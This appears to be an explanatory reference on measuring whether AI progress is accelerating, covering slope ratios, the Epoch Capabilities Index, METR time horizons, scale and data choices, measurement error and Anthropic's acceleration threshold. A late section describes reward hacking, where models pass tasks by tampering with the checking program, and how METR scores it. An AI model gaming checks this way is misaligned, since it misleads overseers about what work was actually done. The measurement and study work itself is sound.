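# Testing whether AI progress is accelerating: trends, ratios and their uncertainty

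## What it means for AI progress to accelerate

AI progress accelerates when AI systems gain capabilities faster than they did before. A few organisations use data to test whether this is happening. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks long-run trends in AI. METR, a non-profit, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes estimates of its own pace. AI developers now use their models to help build the next ones, and if that help makes progress faster, the better models that result may speed it up again. In the extreme case, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without human involvement, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. Much the same methods can test whether the use of AI is accelerating, for instance by measuring a developer's revenue.

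### Level, growth rate and acceleration

A measure has a level, its value on a given date, and a growth rate, the amount it rises per unit of time. Acceleration is an increase in the growth rate. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so the level rose. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown along a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. New models kept setting records throughout that period, but a straight line has a constant growth rate, which produces records without acceleration.

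Some measures multiply instead of adding. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doubled about every seven months over five or six years, as METR's David Rein explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. On an ordinary chart a series like that bends upward ever more steeply: going from one hour to two adds an hour, and going from four to eight adds four. On a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the same series is a straight line. If y₀ is the starting value and D the doubling time, then

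y(t) = y₀ · 2^(t/D), and so log₂ y(t) = log₂ y₀ + t/D.

The slope of the second expression is 1/D, in doublings per unit of time. If D is constant, so is the slope, which means steady exponential growth is not acceleration on this scale, however dramatic it looks on the other. A claim of acceleration therefore means little without a stated scale.

Suppose the doubling time falls from 7 months to 4. The growth rate rises from 12/7, or 1.71, doublings a year to 12/4, or 3, which is 1.75 times as high. The yearly growth factor rises from 3.3 to 8, which is 2.4 times as high. Both ratios describe the same change, but the second makes it look larger. This reference always uses the first, called the slope ratio, which is the growth rate in a later period divided by the growth rate in an earlier one, the baseline period. A slope ratio of 1 means the growth rate has not changed.

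This report uses the slope ratio because the ratio of growth factors depends on the length of time they cover. Over two years instead of one, the factors in the example are 10.8 and 64, and their ratio is 5.9. Over a single month, the ratio is less than 1.1. The slope ratio is 1.75 in every case. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that growth on METR's measure rose from about 3x a year before 2024 to about 10x a year. Dividing 10 by 3 gives 3.3, but the slope ratio is log 10 / log 3, or 2.1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated a "90% acceleration" to April 2024, which is a slope ratio of 1.9.

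### Three shapes that look alike early on

When a few new models land above the old trend line, at least three things may have happened. A step change raises the level once, after which growth continues at its old rate. A lasting change of slope moves the growth rate to a new value, where it stays. Continuous upward curvature means the growth rate keeps rising.

In a hypothetical example, an index has risen by 10 points a year for some time, then gains 10 points in the next six months, where the old trend would have given 5. All three shapes fit that gain exactly but diverge afterwards.

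| Shape | What happened in the six months | Gain over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Step change | A jump of 5 points, with growth still at 10 a year | 10 points |
| Lasting change of slope | Growth at 20 points a year from the first day | 20 points |
| Upward curvature | Growth climbing evenly from 10 to 30 points a year | 50 points |

After a step change, every later milestone arrives half a year early, but progress continues at its old rate. A lasting change of slope widens the gap from the old trend by 10 points each year. Under curvature, a forecaster who measures the new growth rate and extends it in a straight line will be too low, and by more each time. The size of the error depends on the curve. The even climb in the table is a quadratic, one of the gentler curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also fitted exponential curves and a hyperbolic one, y =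 a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. The shapes can also combine. That analysis found a speed-up on three of four measures, and its best fit had both a jump and a steeper slope. However, several curved fits did nearly as well on any single measure, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

Telling a one-off jump from a sustained acceleration nearly always takes later data, as it did for Anthropic's models in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's in-house index. That trend, drawn through eight models, rose about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of schedule. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above the same line, according to Anthropic documentation quoted in a comment on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*. This made Mythos Preview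 look like a one-off, but Opus 4.7 was a weaker model, so its position could not settle where the frontier was heading. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone allowed the step-change reading, but argues that it became untenable once METR published data points for Anthropic's unreleased models.

### How the three main measures work

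A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a score attached. Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years: early models score close to zero on it, later ones close to the maximum, and neither end tells models apart. The ECI gets around this by joining many benchmarks together, 37 of them by the count of Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The technique is item response theory, which comes from the scoring of human exams. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time, from whatever results exist, and so a model need not have taken every test. Epoch AI wrote out the formula for a sister index of mathematics problems:

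probability of a correct answer = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% of the time when it is two units above. A fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on a question by a fixed factor. In that sense the scale is already logarithmic, and the growth rate is the number of points gained per year.

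Epoch AI then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. These values are arbitrary, like the 0 and 100 that Celsius assigns to water's freezing and boiling points. They don't affect the ratio of two slopes, because multiplying every score by a constant multiplies both slopes by that constant, which then cancels. Nonlinear transformations of the scale do change the ratio.

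The AECI is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It uses the same method and adds internal benchmarks and unreleased models, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and safety findings (Anthropic, 2026). According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few results linking the internal benchmarks to the public ones. A score of 155 on the AECI is therefore not equivalent to 155 on the ECI. Outsiders cannot recompute AECI scores, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (abstatisticalconsulting) reads them off a published chart.

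METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR collects tasks that range from a few seconds to eight or ten hours of work, most of them in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. It has people with relevant expertise attempt many of them and estimates the time for the rest. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person does not dominate. Attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, where the ordinary average would give two and a half. METR leaves out failed attempts, although, as Rein conceded, a failure by a competent person is also a sign of difficulty. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people four hours, but it may finish such a task in minutes.

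### Fitted slopes and confidence intervals

Scores scatter around any trend, so analysts estimate a growth rate by fitting a line. The usual method, least squares, picks the line y = a + bt that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the data points. The slope b is the estimated growth rate. It uses every point in the series, whereas dividing the total gain by the elapsed time uses only the first and last. On the ECI, the record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) went from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026. Those two scores give a rate of just under 15 points a year, while Epoch AI's fitted line gives 14. Anthropic looks for acceleration on the AECI by fitting two joined lines with different slopes and dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

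Each estimate carries some error, which analysts usually express as a confidence interval. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a width equal to about five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The 90% means that, over many repeated samples, nine in ten intervals made this way would contain the true value. Saying that this particular range has a 90% chance of containing the true score requires a further assumption about which values were likely beforehand. When the interval for a slope ratio includes 1, the slope may still have changed, and there may just be too little data to tell.

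The more serious limit is that an interval reflects only the sources of error included in the calculation. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic was a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to figures quoted in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

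### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, ties safety measures to the size of the slope ratio and to its cause. Version 3.4, effective from July 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to progress at twice both the rate it would expect, and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant AI contributions to research. It must be plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity. The trend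 must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Under the policy's definition, the rate of progress has doubled when one year brings the progress that would take two years at the baseline rate. If baseline progress multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, a doubled rate multiplies it by 81. The slope ratio is 2 because 81 is 9 squared, although the yearly factor is nine times as large. An earlier version of the policy could also be read to mean that AI doubles researchers' productivity, but Anthropic ruled out that reading in April 2026.

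The words "or expect" have turned out to matter a great deal. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet it, while calling the judgement uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, finds the two documents compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's future pace. A decision followed at the end of that month, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

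The threshold combines three questions. One is whether the growth rate changed at all. A step change would give Anthropic a striking new model without changing the rate. The policy sets a minimum length for the baseline period but not for the faster period, so it is little help in distinguishing a one-time jump from a lasting change in the growth rate.

The policy requires the rate of progress to be at least double both of its baselines. A slope ratio of 1.6 would be a large acceleration but would not meet that requirement. Because the faster baseline determines the threshold, the choice of the earlier period can decide the result.

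The policy requires only that AI plausibly caused the doubling, a lower standard than it applies to the doubling itself. The cause still has to be established separately, because a trend line does not show it. A doubling caused by the company buying far more compute would not count. AI could also do much of the research without any acceleration showing up, if growth in compute slowed and the help from AI only made up the shortfall.

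## Choosing the scale and the models to include

Before fitting a line, an analyst has to choose a vertical scale and which models to plot. Either choice can make progress appear to accelerate when it isn't, or hide a real acceleration.

In an invented example, a series of models takes a test. The first model's ability is three log-odds units below the test's difficulty, and ability rises by one unit a year. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so each extra unit multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

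| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Ability grows at a constant rate throughout, but the scores alone suggest that progress sped up and then slowed down. The score rises by 11 points a year for the first two years, 23 points a year for the next two (a slope ratio of 2.1), and 11 points a year after that (a ratio of about 0.5). The slope changes because the curve that converts ability into a score is S-shaped. One more unit of ability adds 23 points near 50% and about seven near either end.

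A scale without a ceiling can also mislead. Suppose a system's reliability rises from 95% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 20 to 25, 33, 50 and then 100, and at 100% reliability it is infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a similar pair of measures to show that a curve can go to infinity on one scale just because the system has stopped making mistakes. He notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures.

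### What survives a change of scale

Shifting or stretching a scale, as in the rescaling of the ECI, leaves the slope ratio alone, but bending it does not. If the new score is z = g(y), where y is the old score, the slope at level y is g′(y) times the old slope, and so, approximately,

new slope ratio = old slope ratio × g′(y₂) / g′(y₁),

where y₁ and y₂ are typical levels in the baseline period and the later one. Later models nearly always sit higher, so a scale that stretches the top adds acceleration and a scale that squeezes the top removes it. The formula also gives the size of distortion a sceptic needs. To explain away a slope ratio of 1.9, one index point in the later period would have to represent only about half as much capability as a point in the baseline period.

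Two reasonable scales can show very different trends for the same progress in chess. Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, but Ord points out that the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes ordinal scales, which keep their meaning under any strictly increasing transformation, from interval scales, which keep it only when scores are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one. A slope ratio compares differences between scores, so it needs an interval scale. An ordinal scale is enough to determine which of two models is better, which models set records, and when a model first reached a given level.

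However, smoothly bending the scale cannot create a sharp corner in the trend. The level is the same just before and just after a sudden break, so the two g′ terms cancel and the ratio of the slopes on either side is the same on every smooth scale. This has limited use in practice because records arrive months apart, and a few points are rarely enough to distinguish a corner from a curve. The scale itself can also have a corner where one set of tests takes over from another.

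### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

Lewis (2026) bases a general objection on these difficulties in *General capability*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. Lewis argues that no existing measure has the units that claims about the speed of AI progress need.

The argument starts from the requirement for an interval scale and adds that a score measures capability only indirectly. The score reflects whatever the test measures, which in turn reflects the ability people care about. When these relationships are loose, scores can still put two models in the right order, but the size of the gap between them is not reliable. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better.

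Lewis finds that nearly all the measures are only loosely linked to what they are meant to measure. Elo comes closest, because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. The ECI's units come from an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which presented the method behind the index, assumes for simplicity that accuracy rises roughly linearly with capability, and uses an S-shaped curve that flattens near the floor and the ceiling. Lewis grants that a different curve would change little. The less secure assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from its position and steepness, so that chess puzzles and science questions relate to general ability in the same way. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

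Time horizons have a natural unit, the minute, but capability may not be proportional to minutes. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings. That seems more sensible, but an analyst who chooses the logarithmic scale for this reason is relying on their own judgment of how big the advance was.

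The last premise is that tests and models develop together, since researchers write tests that can distinguish between the models available at the time. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, at about the same time as reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the newer tests have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of the older ones. METR's suite also combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and models' scores start to rise faster at about the point where they move from the short tasks to the longer ones. The speed-up that both measures show in 2024 might therefore come partly from the tests, in which case their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lewis considers the evidence for this suggestive but far from conclusive. Anthropic similarly named the choice of benchmarks as the greatest uncertainty in the AECI, because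 a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

This is a good objection to the claim that AI is improving twice as fast if no scale is named. It is much weaker against the claim that the ECI is rising twice as fast, because the ECI is a defined quantity. Part of the objection can also be tested. A reader suggested refitting the index with other curves, and scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would survive the first test and shrink only mildly in the second, though he would not take either result as proof that it was real. If he is right, the choice of curve and the use of newer benchmarks distort the index too little to explain a near-doubling of its growth rate.

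### Depending less on the units

One response is to report a lead in months, as with Mythos Preview's five-month lead. This is the time the old trend would have needed to reach the new model's score. Within the range of scores that earlier models have covered, the lead depends only on the order of the scores. If a rival's June model matches the leader's January model, the gap is five months whatever scale is used.

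To measure how early a new record is, the analyst has to extend the old trend, and the result again depends on the scale. Suppose the year 3 model in the invented test scores 73% instead of 50%. It is one year early on the ability scale but more than three years early on the percentage scale, where a straight line through the first three scores would not reach 73% until a few months into year 6.

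*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a common threshold for the main AI companies that is easy to convert into a lead. A model would cross it by making progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. At that rate, three months bring 15 months of ordinary progress, which is a lead of a year. A benchmark's absolute level doesn't matter for this purpose, but it has to measure the rate of change correctly, and bending distorts that rate.

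Another reply is to compare several measures. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *General capability*, a reader cites a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and METR's time horizons as partial validation. The correlation is evidence that the two measures track something in common, but it is weak evidence about acceleration, because any two series that rise over time will correlate. In the invented test, ability and score have a correlation of 0.99, but one has a slope ratio of 1 and the other 2.1, so analysts should compare slope ratios instead of relying on the correlation.

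Measures that share a bias also shouldn't be counted separately. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an earlier forum post, suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may be worth about three data points. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models directly on the tasks because a computer can check the answers. WeirdML, which showed no speed-up, gives a model five attempts at unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools. This difference suggests that the speed-up may cover a narrower range of tasks than the headline measures imply, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could have missed a change.

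A scale can also measure an outcome that people already care about. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends quantities such as the time people save with AI help or the profits an AI agent makes, and otherwise tracking specific milestones. Lewis prefers money as the least bad option. The meaning of a dollar of revenue is clear, but revenue also depends on prices, products and habits, and it often lags behind the models. Revenue's slope ratio could therefore rise because of a better product with no change in capability, or stay low because of slow adoption while capability grows quickly.

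### Which models become data points

After choosing a scale, the analyst has to turn a list of models into a series. Epoch AI prepared each of its datasets in four ways.

| Preparation | What goes into the fit | Likely effect on the slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Each model that scored strictly higher than all earlier ones | Upward if releases become more frequent, because lucky scores are likelier to set records |
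| Named releases | Mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Either way, depending on what the companies choose to number |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day | Upward if releases become more frequent |
| Daily interpolated | A straight line from each record to the next, read off daily | Little effect from frequency itself, but lucky records remain |

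More frequent model releases can look like faster progress. In a hypothetical case, ability grows by a steady 10 points a year, and every new model reflects the ability of its day. Developers release one model a year for two years, then one a month for the next two years. In the first period, the daily maximum is a staircase with two long steps, and a least-squares line through it rises by only 7.5 points a year. In the second period, it has 24 small steps, and the fitted slope is almost exactly 10. (With n equal steps, the fitted slope is the true slope times 1 − 1/n².) The slope ratio is 1.33, even though ability grew at the same rate throughout. Interpolation, which joins the records with straight lines, gives a slope of 10 in both periods.

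A subtler problem with the record rule is that it favors lucky scores. Suppose four equally able models come out together, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the four will be about two points too high on average, whereas a single model's score would be right on average. At 14 points a year, two points is about seven weeks of progress. If the market goes from one release a quarter to four, the record scores will therefore show a little spurious progress during the change.

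Counting only record-setting models can also exclude a model that would weaken the conclusion. Anthropic's slope ratio leaves out Claude Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview and so set no record, according to the company's documentation as quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. Leaving out a later, lower score raises the ratio, though the choice is defensible for a series meant to follow the frontier. Anthropic also keeps only each model's best result across its thinking and effort settings, which control how much the model computes before it answers. This rule favours the later period if newer models offer more settings or benefit more from extra computation.

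Epoch AI's broad conclusions on its own question held under all four preparations of the data. The choice of preparation may matter more for a smaller dataset. Anthropic's series has only a handful of points, and whether the last one is on trend or well above it can depend on a single inclusion rule.

### Whose models, and on which date

The trend in one developer's scores depends both on how fast the frontier is moving and on whether the developer is catching up or falling behind. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points a year and a company has kept pace from seven points behind. If the company catches up within a year, it gains 21 points and its slope ratio is 1.5, even though the frontier has not sped up. A company that loses its lead shows a slowdown even if the frontier has not slowed.

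Pooling all developers creates a bias towards acceleration. Suppose company A stands at 150 and gains 10 points a year, while company B stands at 145 and gains 20. B takes the lead after six months, and the record series then rises twice as fast as before, although neither company has changed its speed. When each developer progresses along a straight line, a change of leader always makes the frontier steeper, because only a faster company can overtake the leader. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* fits a separate baseline to each company, which avoids this bias but not the one from catching up. Someone asking whether AI has sped up a particular company's research needs that company's series, and should check whether its rivals moved in the same way.

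If a developer publishes scores for its unreleased models only from a certain date, including them raises the slope ratio, because the earlier part of the series left such models out. Excluding all unreleased models can also distort the trend. When developers hold models back for longer, the public series slows even if research continues at full speed, then jumps when they release the delayed models. The choice also affects models that are announced but not generally available. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had published scores for Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners. A series of generally available models would have ended with Opus 4.7, near the old trend, while a series of all announced models would have included Mythos Preview, far above it.

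The choice of date matters in a similar way. Outsiders usually know only a model's release date, which comes some time after training ends. A constant delay shifts the whole series in time without changing its slopes, but a changing delay alters them. If two models finish training 12 months apart, and the first is released after six months and the second after three, their releases are nine months apart and the same gain looks 1.33 times as fast. If the delay instead grows by three months, the releases are 15 months apart and growth looks 0.8 times as fast. Dates for the end of training suit questions about the pace of research, and release dates suit those about what the public can use.

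### What to write down before fitting

Two scales, four preparations, and two options each for developers, unreleased models and dates already give 64 possible series from the same scores. An analyst who tries them all and publishes the steepest will probably find some acceleration in any dataset. The remedy is to choose a main analysis in writing before seeing any slopes, and to publish the slope ratio under the other options beside it. The written plan should cover:

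- the question, and whether it concerns one company's research, the whole frontier or what the public can use;
- the measure and its version, including whether to take logarithms and why equal steps on that scale should count as equal progress;
- the benchmarks, and whether a test newer than a model may count towards that model's score;
- the rule for data points, with the treatment of minor variants, effort settings and the gaps between releases;
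- the developers, and whether unreleased models count in both periods or in neither;
- the date that each model receives, and what to do when only an approximate one exists;
- the baseline period, and the breakpoint or the rule for finding it;
- any exclusions, each with a reason that does not depend on where the model falls relative to the trend.

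## Measurement error, test ceilings and revised data

A written plan fixes which scores go into a fit, but every score still contains some error. Whether an error matters for a growth rate depends on how it varies with the models' dates. If tᵢ is the date of model i, t̄ the average date and eᵢ the error in that model's score, the errors change the least-squares slope by

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)eᵢ / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

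An error of the same size in every score doesn't change the slope, because the distances from the average date add up to zero. Independent errors, which vary at random from model to model, leave the slope right on average but widen the interval around it. An error shared only by the newest models biases the slope.

In an invented example, an index rises by 14 points a year, and seven models are released at even intervals over one year. Each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, about what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. The estimated slope has a standard error of 2.3 points a year, so its 95% interval extends about 4.5 points either way. Spreading the seven models over two years would halve the standard error, while having 14 models in one year would reduce it only to 1.7.

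If a shared error also makes the last two scores three points too high, the estimated slope rises by 3.2 points a year, to about 17. Running the same tests more often narrows the interval but leaves it centred on the wrong value.

### Carrying score error into the slope

In a March research note, METR (2026) sets out how it gets from test results to a horizon and an interval. It models the chance of success on a task as

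p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. It fits h and β separately for each model, and gives large families less weight per task.

The interval comes from a bootstrap, which uses the existing tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks METR might have written. Each round draws task families at random with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task, and refits the curve to get a new horizon estimate. The interval is the middle 95% of the estimates from many rounds, and it often extends to a factor of two in both directions.

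To carry this error into a growth rate, the analyst fits a trend line through all the models' horizons in every bootstrap round and records its slope. Each round must use the same redrawn tasks for all the models. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, which is fine for a single horizon but leaves out the errors that models have in common.

Those shared errors can greatly reduce the uncertainty in a comparison between two models. An interval of a factor of two either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. If the two models' errors are independent, the number of doublings between them has a standard deviation of 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because the same lucky or unlucky choice of tasks affects both models, the standard deviation is only 0.32. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals even when the test can distinguish between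 them.

The same joint procedure works for the ECI, with benchmarks in place of task families. Each round redraws the benchmarks, re-estimates every model's score and refits the line. However, a bootstrap can only redraw what is already in the collection, so if a suite has no week-long tasks, the interval will not reflect that gap.

### Errors in the human times

METR's intervals treat the human times for its tasks as exact. METR estimates in its note that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For the tasks whose times METR had to estimate, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

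Much of this error does not affect the growth rate. If every human time is 50% too long, every horizon is 50% too long, and the number of doublings between models stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the trend. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

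The same analysis identifies one bias it could not test. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish faster and make those tasks look shorter than they are. This would lower the newest models' measured horizons more than the older models' and make growth look slower than it is.

Random error in task lengths has the opposite effect near the top of the suite. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it towards the top. METR's note estimates the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This cut the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 0.64 doublings. It made no substantial difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5. The size of the correction is very uncertain,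 and the note could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. But this kind of error can create apparent acceleration, since it affects only the latest points.

Leaked answers could also distort the measured trend. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that around a third of the task families he could check in METR's main collection had public solutions, which models may have seen in training. He also criticises the human completion times, which came from about three people per task, recruited largely through METR's professional network and paid by the hour. Slow or unrepresentative workers mostly affect the level of the horizons, but leaks can affect the slope if newer models have memorised more of the answers.

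METR refitted its time horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks it counts as public. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing a few machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so a leak is not the most likely explanation. Even so, removing a few tasks can lower the latest model's estimated horizon by about three-quarters of a doubling.

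The relation between human time and difficulty for AI can also distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relation from the data instead of assuming a straight line on the log scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Leading models crossed the flat region between GPT-4, at about four minutes in March 2023, and o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024, so growth in the horizon probably overstates progress over that period. This would make the slope ratio too high if that period is the later one in a comparison, and too low if it is the baseline.

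### When models reach the end of the test

METR's suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. No task exceeds 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, the suite has no harder ones to show where it would start to fail, so the fitted curve has to extend beyond the data.

Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point in February 2026. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

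Even very easy tasks can change the estimated horizon. As an experiment in its note, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's recorded performance, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length.

METR (2026) called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It also added a warning to the page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

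"At least 16 hours" is a lower bound, and there are two tempting ways to mishandle it. Entering it as exactly 16 hours pulls the slope down if the true value is higher. Dropping the model also tends to pull the slope down, because only the strongest models reach the ceiling. A censored regression uses the bound for what it is. For an ordinary point, the fit takes into account how close the line passes to the measured value. For a lower bound L, it uses only the probability that the model's value exceeds L:

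P(y > L) = 1 − Φ((L − a − bt)/s),

where a + bt is the height of the line at the model's date, s is the spread of points around the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the line passes exactly through the bound, the probability is 50%. At one standard deviation above the bound it is 84%, at two it is 98%, and beyond that it hardly changes. The bound therefore counts against slow growth but barely distinguishes between fast and very fast growth.

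A simpler check is to repeat the fit with several possible values. In a hypothetical series, the horizon is one hour at the start of a year and at least 16 hours at the end. A final value of 16 hours means four doublings, or one every three months. The doubling time falls to 2.4 months if the final value is 32 hours, and to two months if it is 64. If the 16-hour bound is right, the doubling time is therefore three months or less. But the bound depends on a handful of tasks and may be too high, so the check should include a value or two below it.

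Once every new model is at the ceiling, the suite cannot show whether growth has sped up again, though it can still show a sharp slowdown if new models start to fall below 16 hours.

### How the scoring of cheating changes a horizon

An AI model sometimes passes a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the program that checks the answer. This is called reward hacking. METR flags suspicious attempts with keyword searches, language models and manual checks, and human reviewers then decide whether to rescore them.

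METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three horizons, depending on how cheating was scored: 11.3 hours if it counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were left out, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. The lowest and highest values are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The upper two are also far beyond the 16 hours that the suite can measure reliably.

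Under the strictest rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Opus 4.6, a model five months older, and METR's series shows no progress over that time. But in Epoch AI's ECI table, Sol scores 161.1 and Opus 4.6 scores 155.0, a gap of six points, or about five months of growth at 14 points a year. The strictest rule therefore probably understates Sol's ability. A model that cheats on a task may also be able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success has the opposite problem, because it credits the model with work it did not do.

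If newer models cheat more often than older ones, either rule biases the slope. The written plan should therefore specify one rule for every model in the series.

### How revisions have changed the measured trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human time of 53 others. This narrowed the intervals. For example, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The revision also changed the horizons of models METR had already tested.

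| Model | Old horizon | New horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −0.6 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +0.1 |

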